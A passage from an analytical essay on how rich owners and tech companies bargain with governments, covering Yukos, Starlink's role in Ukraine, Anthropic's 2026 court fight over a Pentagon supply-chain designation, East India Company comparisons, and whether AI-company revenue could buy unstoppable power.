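Whether a ruler gains from seizing a rich subject's property depends on how long he expects to stay in power. Suppose a seizure brings in $10 billion at once but lowers tax revenue by $1 billion a year because other owners invest less. Ignoring interest, the ruler gains only if he expects to leave within ten years. Putin planned to stay but seized property anyway. Guriev and Rachinsky conclude that he valued the credibility of his threats more than economic growth. High oil prices also made the damage easier to bear, and oil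 fields, unlike engineers and bank deposits, can't leave the country.

The state may also run a seized company badly. Between 1999 and 2003, output rose by 62% at the oil companies that oligarchs had acquired through loans for shares, compared with 15% at state-owned oil companies. This comparison may exaggerate the oligarchs' skill, since their companies started from a lower level of productivity, but the gap is large.

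*Ruling Elites' Rotation and Asset Ownership* (Polishchuk and Syunyaev, 2014) argues that rulers who own businesses and may lose office have a personal reason to respect property, because they want rules that would protect them afterwards. Short terms in office could therefore make a ruler more or less likely to seize property, depending on what the ruler owns. This motive gives owners little protection in Russia, where the same man has held power since 2000.

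A ruler also has to be careful with owners he needs. Yeltsin could hardly have jailed the men who were paying for his campaign in 1996. General Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea in 1961 and began with 24 arrests in a crackdown on the country's richest families. The richest man, Samsung's founder Lee Byung-chol, paid fines. But none of the large family businesses lost a serious part of its wealth, and those that succeeded in exporting later received cheap state loans, because Park needed them to build industries that did not yet exist. The Russian state did not need Khodorkovsky in the same way, since Rosneft could pump oil from his wells without him.

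Courts can protect assets outside the ruler's territory. Former managers and shareholders of Yukos fought the state's sale of its Dutch subsidiary, mostly in Dutch courts, and eventually regained control of it. The *Yukos Judgment* (2019), an English ruling in a related case, counted 34 relevant sets of proceedings. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded Yukos's former majority shareholders $50 billion, which Russia refused to pay. None of this restored the oil fields in Siberia, over which Russian courts had final authority.

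Even a strong ruler may struggle to limit seizures to the people he wants to punish. Guriev and Rachinsky predicted that officials would use the fear created by the Yukos case to demand more bribes from other businesses. A decade later, Putin complained that investigators had opened about 200,000 cases against businesspeople in one year, only 15% of which had ended in conviction.

### What this implies for democracies

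Democracies can break up a powerful company without ruining its owner. In 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered the division of Standard Oil, which dominated the American oil industry. Its founder, John D. Rockefeller, kept his share of each successor company and became even richer as their value rose. The breakup left his property intact because an independent court had decided the case under a law that applied to everyone. Italy's independent courts also convicted Berlusconi despite his money and television channels.

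Even with these courts, presidents and ministers can cancel contracts, delay licences or oppose mergers. A company's owners may lose a lot of money before any judge rules, as Tesla's shareholders did when Trump threatened Musk's contracts. But American companies can fight back in court, as the AI company Anthropic did when the Pentagon labelled it a security risk, whereas Khodorkovsky had no judge in Moscow who could overrule the Kremlin.

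Rich people in a democracy therefore owe much of their security to institutions they do not own, and those who use money to weaken the courts also weaken their own protection. According to Sonin, the economist Joseph Stiglitz argued that Russia's oligarchs never supported equal protection of property and often blocked it, turning to the law only when their ties to the Kremlin weakened. Guriev and Rachinsky found, however, that the oligarchs' association did lobby for competent courts after 2000. By then Putin already controlled the prosecutors, and the oligarchs had little bargaining power left.

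## What tech companies gain when governments depend on them

General Park spared South Korea's richest families because he needed them to build new industries. Some governments now need technology companies in a similar way. Ukraine's army relies on satellites owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, and American defence agencies have used AI models from Anthropic since 2024. Such dependence gives a company influence apart from any donations it makes, and in Ukraine that influence has affected where soldiers could fight.

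### Refusing a service and commanding a force

Military work has become a large business for tech companies. William Dalrymple, a historian of the East India Company, lists some of the contracts in an August 2026 essay reprinted in DT Next. Palantir, a data-analysis company, gets more than 40% of its revenue from the US government and has a $1.3 billion contract for the Pentagon's AI targeting programme. Israel's government, including its armed forces, buys cloud and AI services from Google and Amazon under a $1.2 billion contract. The Pentagon has given OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

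A supplier may be able to stop a military operation by withholding a service it depends on, but unlike a commander, it can't order one to begin. A supplier that withholds its service may also lose the customer and its influence, whereas a commander still has his troops after giving an order. The power to withhold a service therefore gives a supplier influence rather than military control, because the government still decides whether and whom to fight.

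Companies also differ in how directly they can withhold what they sell. SpaceX can switch Starlink, its satellite internet service, on or off for a particular area. Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. It can only set limits in the contract, train the model before delivery to refuse certain tasks, or decline to supply the next version.

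### How much a supplier can extract

A supplier's leverage over a government depends on *substitutability*, which is how easily the government can replace it. Suppose a government gets 100 units of value from one supplier and 90 from the next best. The first supplier can extract at most 10 units, either as a higher price or as conditions on how the government uses the product, because beyond that the government would do better to switch. With no alternative, the supplier could extract up to 100.

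A government can also punish a supplier, for example by cancelling its other contracts or refusing it a licence. The most the supplier can gain is then

value from this supplier − value from the next best − penalties

The table shows what happens if the government can impose penalties worth 40.

| Value from the next-best supplier | Most the supplier can extract | Net gain after penalties of 40 |
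|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | −30 |
| 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 0 | 100 | 60 |

These are upper limits, because a government that bargains well will keep some of the value. They also depend on how much time the government has to switch. A replacement might be worth only 20 next week, while staff are learning to use it, but 90 in six months. The supplier's leverage would then be 80 in an emergency but 10 in a dispute that lasts six months.

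Microsoft's dispute with an Israeli military intelligence unit shows how little a company achieves by refusing service when the customer has other suppliers. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services, after reports that the unit had used them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The unit reportedly moved its data elsewhere and planned to use Amazon's cloud.

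### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX sent Starlink terminals to Ukraine within days of the Russian invasion in February 2022. After Russian strikes destroyed communications on the ground, the Ukrainian army used Starlink to control drones, correct artillery fire and connect units at the front. Ukraine had no comparable alternative at the time and few ways to penalise an American company, so Musk had far more leverage over Ukraine than he would have had over the United States.

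Accounts of how he used it often confuse two incidents from September 2022, one near Russian-occupied Crimea and the other further north, around Kherson.

Musk refused a Ukrainian request to enable Starlink coverage near Crimea for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet. The Ukrainians had thought that coverage already extended to Crimea, but SpaceX had never enabled it there. He refused because he thought the attack could escalate the war, and he has also said that US sanctions barred SpaceX from offering service there without the government's approval. The Asian Age (2025) says instead that Musk ordered his engineers to disable the coverage, repeating an account in Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk that Isaacson later corrected.

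Musk reportedly ordered Starlink coverage cut around Kherson while Ukrainian troops were already using it. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that he gave it to a senior engineer at SpaceX's California offices, according to Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025). The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* says the affected area included Beryslav, where Ukrainian forces were trying to encircle Russian troops. More than 100 terminals stopped working, drone feeds cut out and the encirclement stalled, according to Particle.news' summary of the coverage, *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*. The summary also says that SpaceX disputed the report as inaccurate.

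The evidence for an outage is stronger than for Musk's order. Five people told Reuters that Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon in a panic while the service was down. Only three people, all unnamed, described the order. Reuters could not establish whether American officials discussed the outage with Musk.

If the Kherson report is right, that incident was the more serious of the two, because troops lost their connection in the middle of an advance. An army that learns before it attacks that its network stops short of Crimea can still change its plans. Even so, Ukraine retook the city of Kherson that November. It later attacked the Russian fleet by other means, and Russia moved many of its warships away from Crimea.

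Musk could obstruct particular operations, but he could not set Ukraine's war aims. In October 2022 he proposed a peace plan that would have left Crimea to Russia. Ukraine's government rejected it and kept using Starlink.

#### The search for alternatives

Governments have responded by trying to depend less on Musk's judgement. In 2023 the Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink service in Ukraine. SpaceX also sells the US government Starshield, a separate military service that officials have more control over.

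Replacing SpaceX altogether is much harder. According to Dalrymple's figures in DT Next, its share of everything put into orbit rose from below 10% in 2014 to around three-quarters in 2025. It has more than 10,000 satellites, almost two-thirds of all working spacecraft. The launch share overstates how much others depend on SpaceX, because most of its rockets carry its own Starlink satellites. But a government that needs to launch a satellite soon has few other choices.

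The United States therefore pays to keep SpaceX's rivals in business. In April 2025 the US Space Force divided 54 planned military launches among three companies.

| Company | Launches | Expected value | Average per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 28 | $5.9 billion | about $210 million |
| United Launch Alliance | 19 | $5.4 billion | about $280 million |
| Blue Origin | 7 | $2.4 billion | about $340 million |

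Part of the price difference arises because some launches are harder than others. The rest is roughly what the Space Force pays to have an alternative supplier. In the earlier example, a government could pay up to 40 units to raise the value of its next-best supplier from 50 to 90, because the first supplier could then extract 40 less.

China has avoided relying on a private owner. It plans two rivals to Starlink, which together are due to have more than 27,000 satellites. A state enterprise runs one, Guowang, and Shanghai's government backs the other, Qianfan. The European Union has ordered a network of about 290 satellites, called IRIS², at a cost of €10.6 billion, but it won't be fully working until around 2030. Germany has paid for Ukraine to use the French company Eutelsat's satellites, but in the spring of 2025 Ukraine had fewer than 1,000 Eutelsat terminals, compared with tens of thousands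 from Starlink.

SpaceX depends on the US government as well. When Trump threatened Musk's government contracts in June 2025, Musk replied that SpaceX would begin retiring Dragon, the spacecraft that carries American astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours. Officials then reviewed SpaceX's contracts and reportedly concluded that the government could not do without most of them. The government's dependence on SpaceX protected the company's contracts from Trump, though it did not save Musk's own role in the government.

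### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had a much weaker position, because the Pentagon could buy similar AI models from other companies. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the history of their dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms let the military use Anthropic's Claude models for purposes including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

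That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not anticipated how far AI could extend surveillance. Amodei, its chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

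On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Amodei that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that it was essential.

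Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of the designation on 4 March.

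The Pentagon's decision to switch suppliers fits the simple example. If Claude was worth 100 to the Pentagon and the next-best model 90, two restrictions that reduced Claude's value by more than 10 would make switching worthwhile. Accepting the restrictions could also have encouraged other suppliers to ask for their own, despite Hegseth's January order that every AI contract must allow any lawful use.

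But the government did much more than switch suppliers. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the threatened loss was at least 20 times the yearly value of the Pentagon agreement. Most of the lost revenue would come from companies rather than the government. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

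#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., on the same day in March, because Hegseth had used two laws to designate it. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. She also pointed to evidence that they did not believe their own warnings. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

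Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. She struck down the designation before her, the ban on contractors' dealings with the company, and most of the agencies' orders to stop using its products, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion about the other designation, upholding it by two votes to one on 25 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, rather than over Anthropic's opinions. The court had already refused to suspend the designation in April, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company"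 against the needs of a military at war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The two courts also saw the danger differently. Lin stressed that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon was running it, and that the Pentagon could test each model beforehand. The majority in Washington stressed the limits that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges worried that such a model might shut down unexpectedly during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Both descriptions may be accurate, because a company can train a model to refuse some requests without being able to turn it off later.

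Defenders of the Pentagon see a company trying to control military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A Pentagon official also testified that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the military to call them in real time for permission to bypass a restriction. That would have given Anthropic a veto over the use of Claude, but the military could still have carried out the operation if it had another model or could manage without one.

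| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Latest ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful, 25 September |
| Practical effect | Other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may do unrelated business with Anthropic | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it |
| Appeals | The government's appeal against the March order was still open in October | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

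Anthropic argues in its petition that the Washington ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three reversals are weak evidence on their own, since they don't show how often the court let such rulings stand.

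#### Money, indispensability or courts

Anthropic's money did little to deter the government. It paid for good lawyers, but the company's large commercial business also gave officials more to threaten, whereas a company that sold only to the Pentagon could have lost only those sales.

Being useful helped Anthropic more. The Pentagon wanted six months to replace Claude, and in April senior White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which the National Security Agency was reportedly already using. Anthropic's usefulness did not prevent the designation, but it helped the company in court, where Lin treated the government's continued interest in Anthropic's products as evidence that officials did not really consider them dangerous.

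The courts gave Anthropic most of its protection, and they acted quickly enough to matter. Lin issued her first order 27 days after the president's announcement, while many contractors were still deciding whether to drop Claude. When the government later argued that Anthropic had kept its federal contracts and that its valuation had risen, she replied that her order was the reason. Anthropic also received outside support of a kind that Russia's other oligarchs did not give Khodorkovsky. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting the company, filed in court in Washington, from 149 former judges, retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity.

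This protection has limits. Courts have preserved Anthropic's business with other customers, but so far they have not restored its business with the Pentagon. Even contractors that can legally use Claude for other work might decide it is not worth the trouble. After the September ruling, lawyers suggested contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

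### Is Big Tech a new East India Company?

Dalrymple argues that the largest tech companies are beginning to resemble the East India Company at its height. He compares their hold on vital services to the Company's hold on trade routes. In the 1820s the Company controlled about three-quarters of the tonnage shipped between Europe and Asia, similar to SpaceX's share of what goes into orbit today. He also points to the tech companies' growing military work and political spending. The biggest tech firms spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025 and have about one lobbyist for every two members of Congress.

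Other scholars describe tech companies and their owners as quasi-sovereign, meaning that they exercise some of the powers of a state. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale argued in 2017 that Amazon and similar platforms have "functional sovereignty" because they set the rules of their marketplaces and settle disputes between traders. The political scientist Ian Bremmer went further in his 2021 essay *The Technopolar Moment*, arguing that the largest companies exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space and increasingly shape world politics.

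These comparisons are much stronger for particular services than for government as a whole. Starlink's owner, for example, can decide where an army has a connection. But Dalrymple himself says that tech companies have no standing armies and have conquered no territory, and there are other differences too.

| | East India Company around 1800 | Large tech company in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Armed force | More than 100,000 soldiers | None |
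| Main source of income | Taxes on land it controlled | Payments from customers and advertisers |
| Legal authority | A charter to wage war, make treaties and govern | Property rights, contracts and licences |

Tech companies' lack of an army matters most when they disagree with a government. In June 2025 the US Army made executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI lieutenant colonels in the reserve. Dalrymple treats the appointments as a direct route into federal power, and they may well give the companies useful contacts. But these executives serve under the Army's command, whereas the East India Company's officers commanded an army for their employer.

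Tech companies also have no tax base. The Company could take a Bengali landholder's estate for unpaid tax, and the people who worked the land could not choose another collector. The closest equivalent is the commission that Apple and Google charge in their app stores, which many developers feel they can't avoid. But regulators and courts in several countries have made both companies change their terms, and neither company can use soldiers to collect what it is owed. The Company also spent its tax income on an army that conquered more land to tax, and no tech company has a similar way to turn revenue into territory.

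Tech companies also have no charter to govern. Dalrymple finds this worrying, because the Company at least had the Crown's authority behind its decisions about war, while Musk answers only to "a share price and his own convictions". He is right that Musk needed nobody's permission to refuse Ukraine's request. Parliament could also change the Company's terms whenever its charter came up for renewal, and tech companies have no charter to renew. But governments can set their contracts to expire and renegotiate the terms then, and they can pass new laws at any time.

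The Company's history also suggests that controlling a vital service does little to protect a company from a determined state. Parliament ended all of the Company's trade in 1833, shortly after the decade in which it carried three-quarters of the tonnage between Europe and Asia. Dalrymple accepts that the American state still has the upper hand when it chooses to use it, and cites the Anthropic dispute. Another example is Meta's agreement to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle a case brought by 47 states.

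His comparison works better for the Company's position in London than for its rule in India. In London it had no troops to use against Parliament and relied on lobbying and on being too important to fail. The Company was also a much bigger part of the economy than any one tech company is today. By Dalrymple's account, its yearly spending in Britain equalled about a quarter of the British government's. A company of the same relative size in the United States would spend about $1.75 trillion a year there, more than twice Amazon's worldwide revenue in 2025.

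The Jagat Seths, the bankers who helped the East India Company win at Plassey, may be a closer match for today's tech companies. Bengal's rulers depended on their credit, and their support helped decide who governed the province. But they had no soldiers, and once the Company controlled the revenue, it could give the government's banking to a rival, much as the Pentagon turned to OpenAI.

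## How much more AI revenue could buy at past rates

The Jagat Seths could finance a change of ruler but could not control the new one. AI companies may become far richer than any banker or supplier before them. This section assumes that they have more money but can turn it into control only on the same terms as in the past, with the same need for allies, loyal staff and legal authority.

### Revenue, market value and cash

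Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes it had issued that convert into shares.

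OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the same quarter, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Its operating loss was $10.9 billion (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026), so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
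| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Annualised revenue, October | about $81 billion | about $50 billion |
| Market value | about $2.2 trillion in early December | $1.25 trillion, sought from investors in November |

Annualised revenue, or the run rate, is what a company would earn in a year if its recent sales continued. Market value is even further from cash the company can spend. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares fell below their offer price within a week. By 4 December they stood about 45% above it, Fortune reported, which implies the $2.2 trillion market value in the table. These changes in share price did not affect how much the company could spend that month.

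Anthropic raised most of its cash from investors. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a close reading of its share prospectus, the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. Its business generated $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

The large tech companies earn far more, but they are spending it on data centres. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). That is more than three-quarters of what the United States spent on its armed forces in 2025. According to The Next Web, data-centre spending has left Alphabet and Meta with negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on operations and new equipment than they take in.

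Adding up the revenues of all these companies would also count some money twice. OpenAI paid Microsoft close to half of its $34 billion of costs in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and Microsoft is also one of OpenAI's main investors. A dollar can therefore go from an investor to an AI company and come back as the investor's revenue. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) highlights this circular financing and the risks it creates for people who own no AI shares.

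### A hypothetical trillion dollars

Imagine an AI company with $1 trillion of yearly revenue, about 12 times Anthropic's current run rate. Suppose it keeps 30% as profit before tax and pays the 21% federal corporate tax rate on all of it. It is left with

$1 trillion × 0.30 × (1 − 0.21) = $237 billion

The example is generous about how much revenue the company would keep. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and some charitable charges, was 15% in the third quarter. The company in the example would keep about $119 billion at that margin and nothing at OpenAI's current margin.

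| Yearly spending | Amount | $237 billion as a share or multiple |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | about $7 trillion | 3.4% |
| US armed forces, 2025 | $954 billion | 25% |
| Russian armed forces, 2025 | $190 billion | 1.2 times |
| All 2024 US federal election campaigns (one cycle) | about $16 billion | 15 times |

OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money, estimated the election figure. The company's profit could pay for all of those campaigns 15 times over, but it would fund the federal government for only 12 days.

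Unlike a fortune, this profit would arrive every year, so it could fund wages and pensions for decades, as the East India Company's land tax did for its sepoys. But the income would be less secure than that tax because an AI company's customers, unlike the Company's taxpayers, can leave.

### Politics is already cheap

Elon Musk's $890 billion fortune is already more than 50 times the cost of the 2024 elections. The four tech companies spend as much on equipment in eight days as all the 2024 federal campaigns cost. Anthropic's cash and credit line at the end of September could have paid for those campaigns nine times over.

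Tech companies would already control Congress if money were all they needed. Musk could have spent ten times as much on the midterms and still used less than 1% of his fortune. He lacked enough persuadable voters and strong candidates, and the extra spending would not have produced more of either.

If the company in the example spent 1% of its yearly profit on politics, it would spend about $4.7 billion over a two-year election cycle, 19 times what the crypto and AI groups together spent on the 2026 midterms. It could fund a challenger in every primary and hire most of the lobbyists in Washington. This would probably bring real gains, because money has worked best in the early selection of candidates and in obscure clauses of laws. The gains would be much less than 19 times as large, because the first few lobbyists win the easiest favours and spending on this scale would attract a lot of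 opposition. Under the softer formula for converting money into control, spending 19 times as much gives only about 1.8 times the control.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also warned in a January essay of a world of "personal fortunes well into the trillions" whose owners have outsize political influence, Fortune (2026) reported. He and his six co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but that would do little to limit their political spending if their fortunes grew that large. The remaining fifth of a $1 trillion fortune would still cover the cost of the 2024 elections 12 times.

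The extra money would buy the most influence in small countries with weak institutions. Bidzina Ivanishvili came to dominate Georgian politics with a fortune of $6.4 billion, and the company in the example would earn 37 times that every year. But Ivanishvili also had local allies, a party and an opponent who accepted defeat. A foreign company would have to find a local leader to back, as Zemurray found Bonilla in Honduras, and would then depend on that leader's continued cooperation.

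### Who gets the cash first

Computing costs are the largest claim on AI revenue. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $451.6 billion of that is due by the end of 2030, or roughly $108 billion a year. That is more than the company's current run-rate revenue of $81 billion, so it has to keep growing just to pay its suppliers.

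The 30% margin in the example already accounts for the cost of the computing that customers use during the year. But a growing company also has to pay for new capacity before it earns anything from it, and companies that fall behind lose out to rivals. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making AI that helps to build better AI the core of its business plan, and as warning that the company will lose to its rivals without such AI. On that view, spending on politics leaves the company less money to compete with, though it might still find the spending worthwhile to prevent a hostile law.

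Anthropic's investors bought their shares in the hope of future profit, although the company plans no dividends, so they will not take cash out of the company soon. Controlling the company also does not make its money the founders' own. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters but no right to any of the profits. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, can elect most of the board.

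These arrangements may not hold in a crisis. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and a revolt by employees and pressure from investors brought him back four days later, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*. Staff and investors overrode the board's formal authority, but they did so to protect the chief executive. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

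The government takes a share through taxes and can raise it. The US corporate tax rate was 35% until 2018. Restoring that rate would take another $42 billion a year from the company in the example, more than twice the cost of the 2024 elections.

Other laws restrict what the remaining money can buy. American companies may not donate to federal candidates, and federal contractors may not donate to super PACs either, although their owners can give super PACs as much of their own money as they like. These rules change who donates more than they limit the total. Laws on force are much stricter. Civilians in the United States cannot buy newly made machine guns, and states prohibit private military units. Financing an expedition from American soil against a country with which the United States is at peace is a federal crime. The profit in the example is more than 200 times what Russia paid Wagner's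 fighters in wages and bonuses, but Wagner existed with the state's permission.

### Could a company outgrow its opponents?

So far the amount of money has mattered, but not how quickly it arrived. Some people in the AI industry think speed could be decisive, because a company might become too powerful to stop before anyone organises against it.

The investor Gavin Baker brought the idea to a wide audience in August 2026, when he said on the *All-In* podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei say that "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic employee, called this "completely false", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World*. Baker thanked him for the correction, but said that several serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and believed it.

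Anthropic's head of communications also called the claim nonsense, as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, pointed out that Amodei had not addressed the quotation himself. Amodei did say that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing, but he said this was very different from only one or a few companies surviving. Baker's report is second-hand and the company denies it, so it is poor evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, though that doesn't settle whether such an outcome is possible.

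*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a post on an online forum, sets out how it might happen. A company would become dominant if it passed a self-sustaining level of power before its rivals could respond. The post calls this level "escape velocity". In simple form, the company wins the race if

time to reach the threshold < time for others to notice + time to agree + time to act

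How much time rivals have depends on how readily they will work together and how much combined power they have. According to the post, Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan all expanded faster than their enemies could unite, and lost after their expansion slowed. Even the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against Hitler. A ten-year transition to much more capable AI would give opponents the same chance to unite, but they might not have it if the transition took less than four years and one company's revenue grew from about $10 billion to tens of trillions of dollars in that time.

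Anthropic's growth is a rough test of the company's side of the race. Its revenue run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May. It passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), and reached $81 billion at the end of October.

| Period whose growth continues | Growth per month | Time from $81 billion to $1 trillion |
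|---|---|---|
| January to May 2026 | about 39% | about 8 months |
| August to October 2026 | about 7.6% | about 34 months |

The second row averages over a period of uneven growth. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a surge in the final month and a warning in the company's filing that growth may slow sharply. Anthropic reportedly expected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, which would mean reaching $1 trillion even later.

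Even $1 trillion in annual revenue would fall short of the threshold at past rates, because the company would keep an amount equal to only a small fraction of the federal budget. At $20 trillion, with the same margin and tax rate, it would keep about $4.7 trillion a year, or two-thirds of federal spending, which would be unprecedented. To reach $20 trillion, the company would need most of the market that Anthropic reportedly planned to describe to investors. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, put that market at more than $30 trillion, based on all the paid work that Anthropic thinks its models could capture.

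#### Rivals and price cuts

Competition has already slowed Anthropic's growth. Its quarterly revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, while OpenAI's grew by nearly 50% after aggressive price cuts. Price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the two quarters. The escape-velocity post describes a price war started by Meta, and the largest AI companies' joint support for open-weight models, as the first signs of a coalition against Anthropic. They may be ordinary competition, but rivals who cut prices to win customers hold back the leader even without coordinating.

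Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it harder to keep a 30% margin. If a free model does a job nearly as well, customers will pay only a little extra for the best one, much as the Pentagon could reject Anthropic's terms because it had other suppliers. Amodei accepts that open weights help somewhat but thinks they are nowhere near enough. In his reply to Baker, he argues that they shift power towards whoever has the most chips, roughly the same leading AI companies and perhaps the chipmakers. This is a good reason to doubt that open weights will spread power evenly, but it doesn't show that a single company would keep its lead, because several companies and governments own large numbers of chips.

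Amodei prefers rules that burden the leading companies and spare smaller competitors, and cites California's AI safety law, which exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. Sacks replies that a regulator would create queues and favour the companies that can afford to comply. Both effects are possible, and which is larger depends on how the rules are written and who writes them.

#### A government needs no coalition

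The military comparison is limited in an important way because Napoleon's enemies had to raise armies and coordinate across borders, whereas an American company already operates inside a state that can tax it, regulate it and arrest its managers without help from allies.

The government can also move quickly. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days in February 2026, and the government began cutting the company off when the deadline expired. Kahn reports that in June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which worried Britain enough that it began assessing the effects of losing such models. Legislation takes longer, but the tax law that set the 21% rate went from introduction in the House to the president's signature in seven weeks in late 2017. Anthropic, by contrast, would need about eight months to reach $1 trillion, even at its growth rate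 of early 2026.

The government also has physical leverage. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, reports that a few factories make almost all advanced AI chips and that most of the chips sit in a fairly small number of large data centres. Local governments can refuse permission for new data centres. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Aaron Regunberg defending a moratorium on building them as "the only leverage we have" to force democratic control. Holly Buck objects that a moratorium would not stop AI development but would change where it happens and who can use AI.

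A government that can act within weeks may not do so. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could speed up technology while people and institutions keep their usual pace. If technology moved ten times as fast, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. As a small example of institutions lagging in an emergency, the paper cites American regulators, who held a key meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the law required 15 days' public notice.

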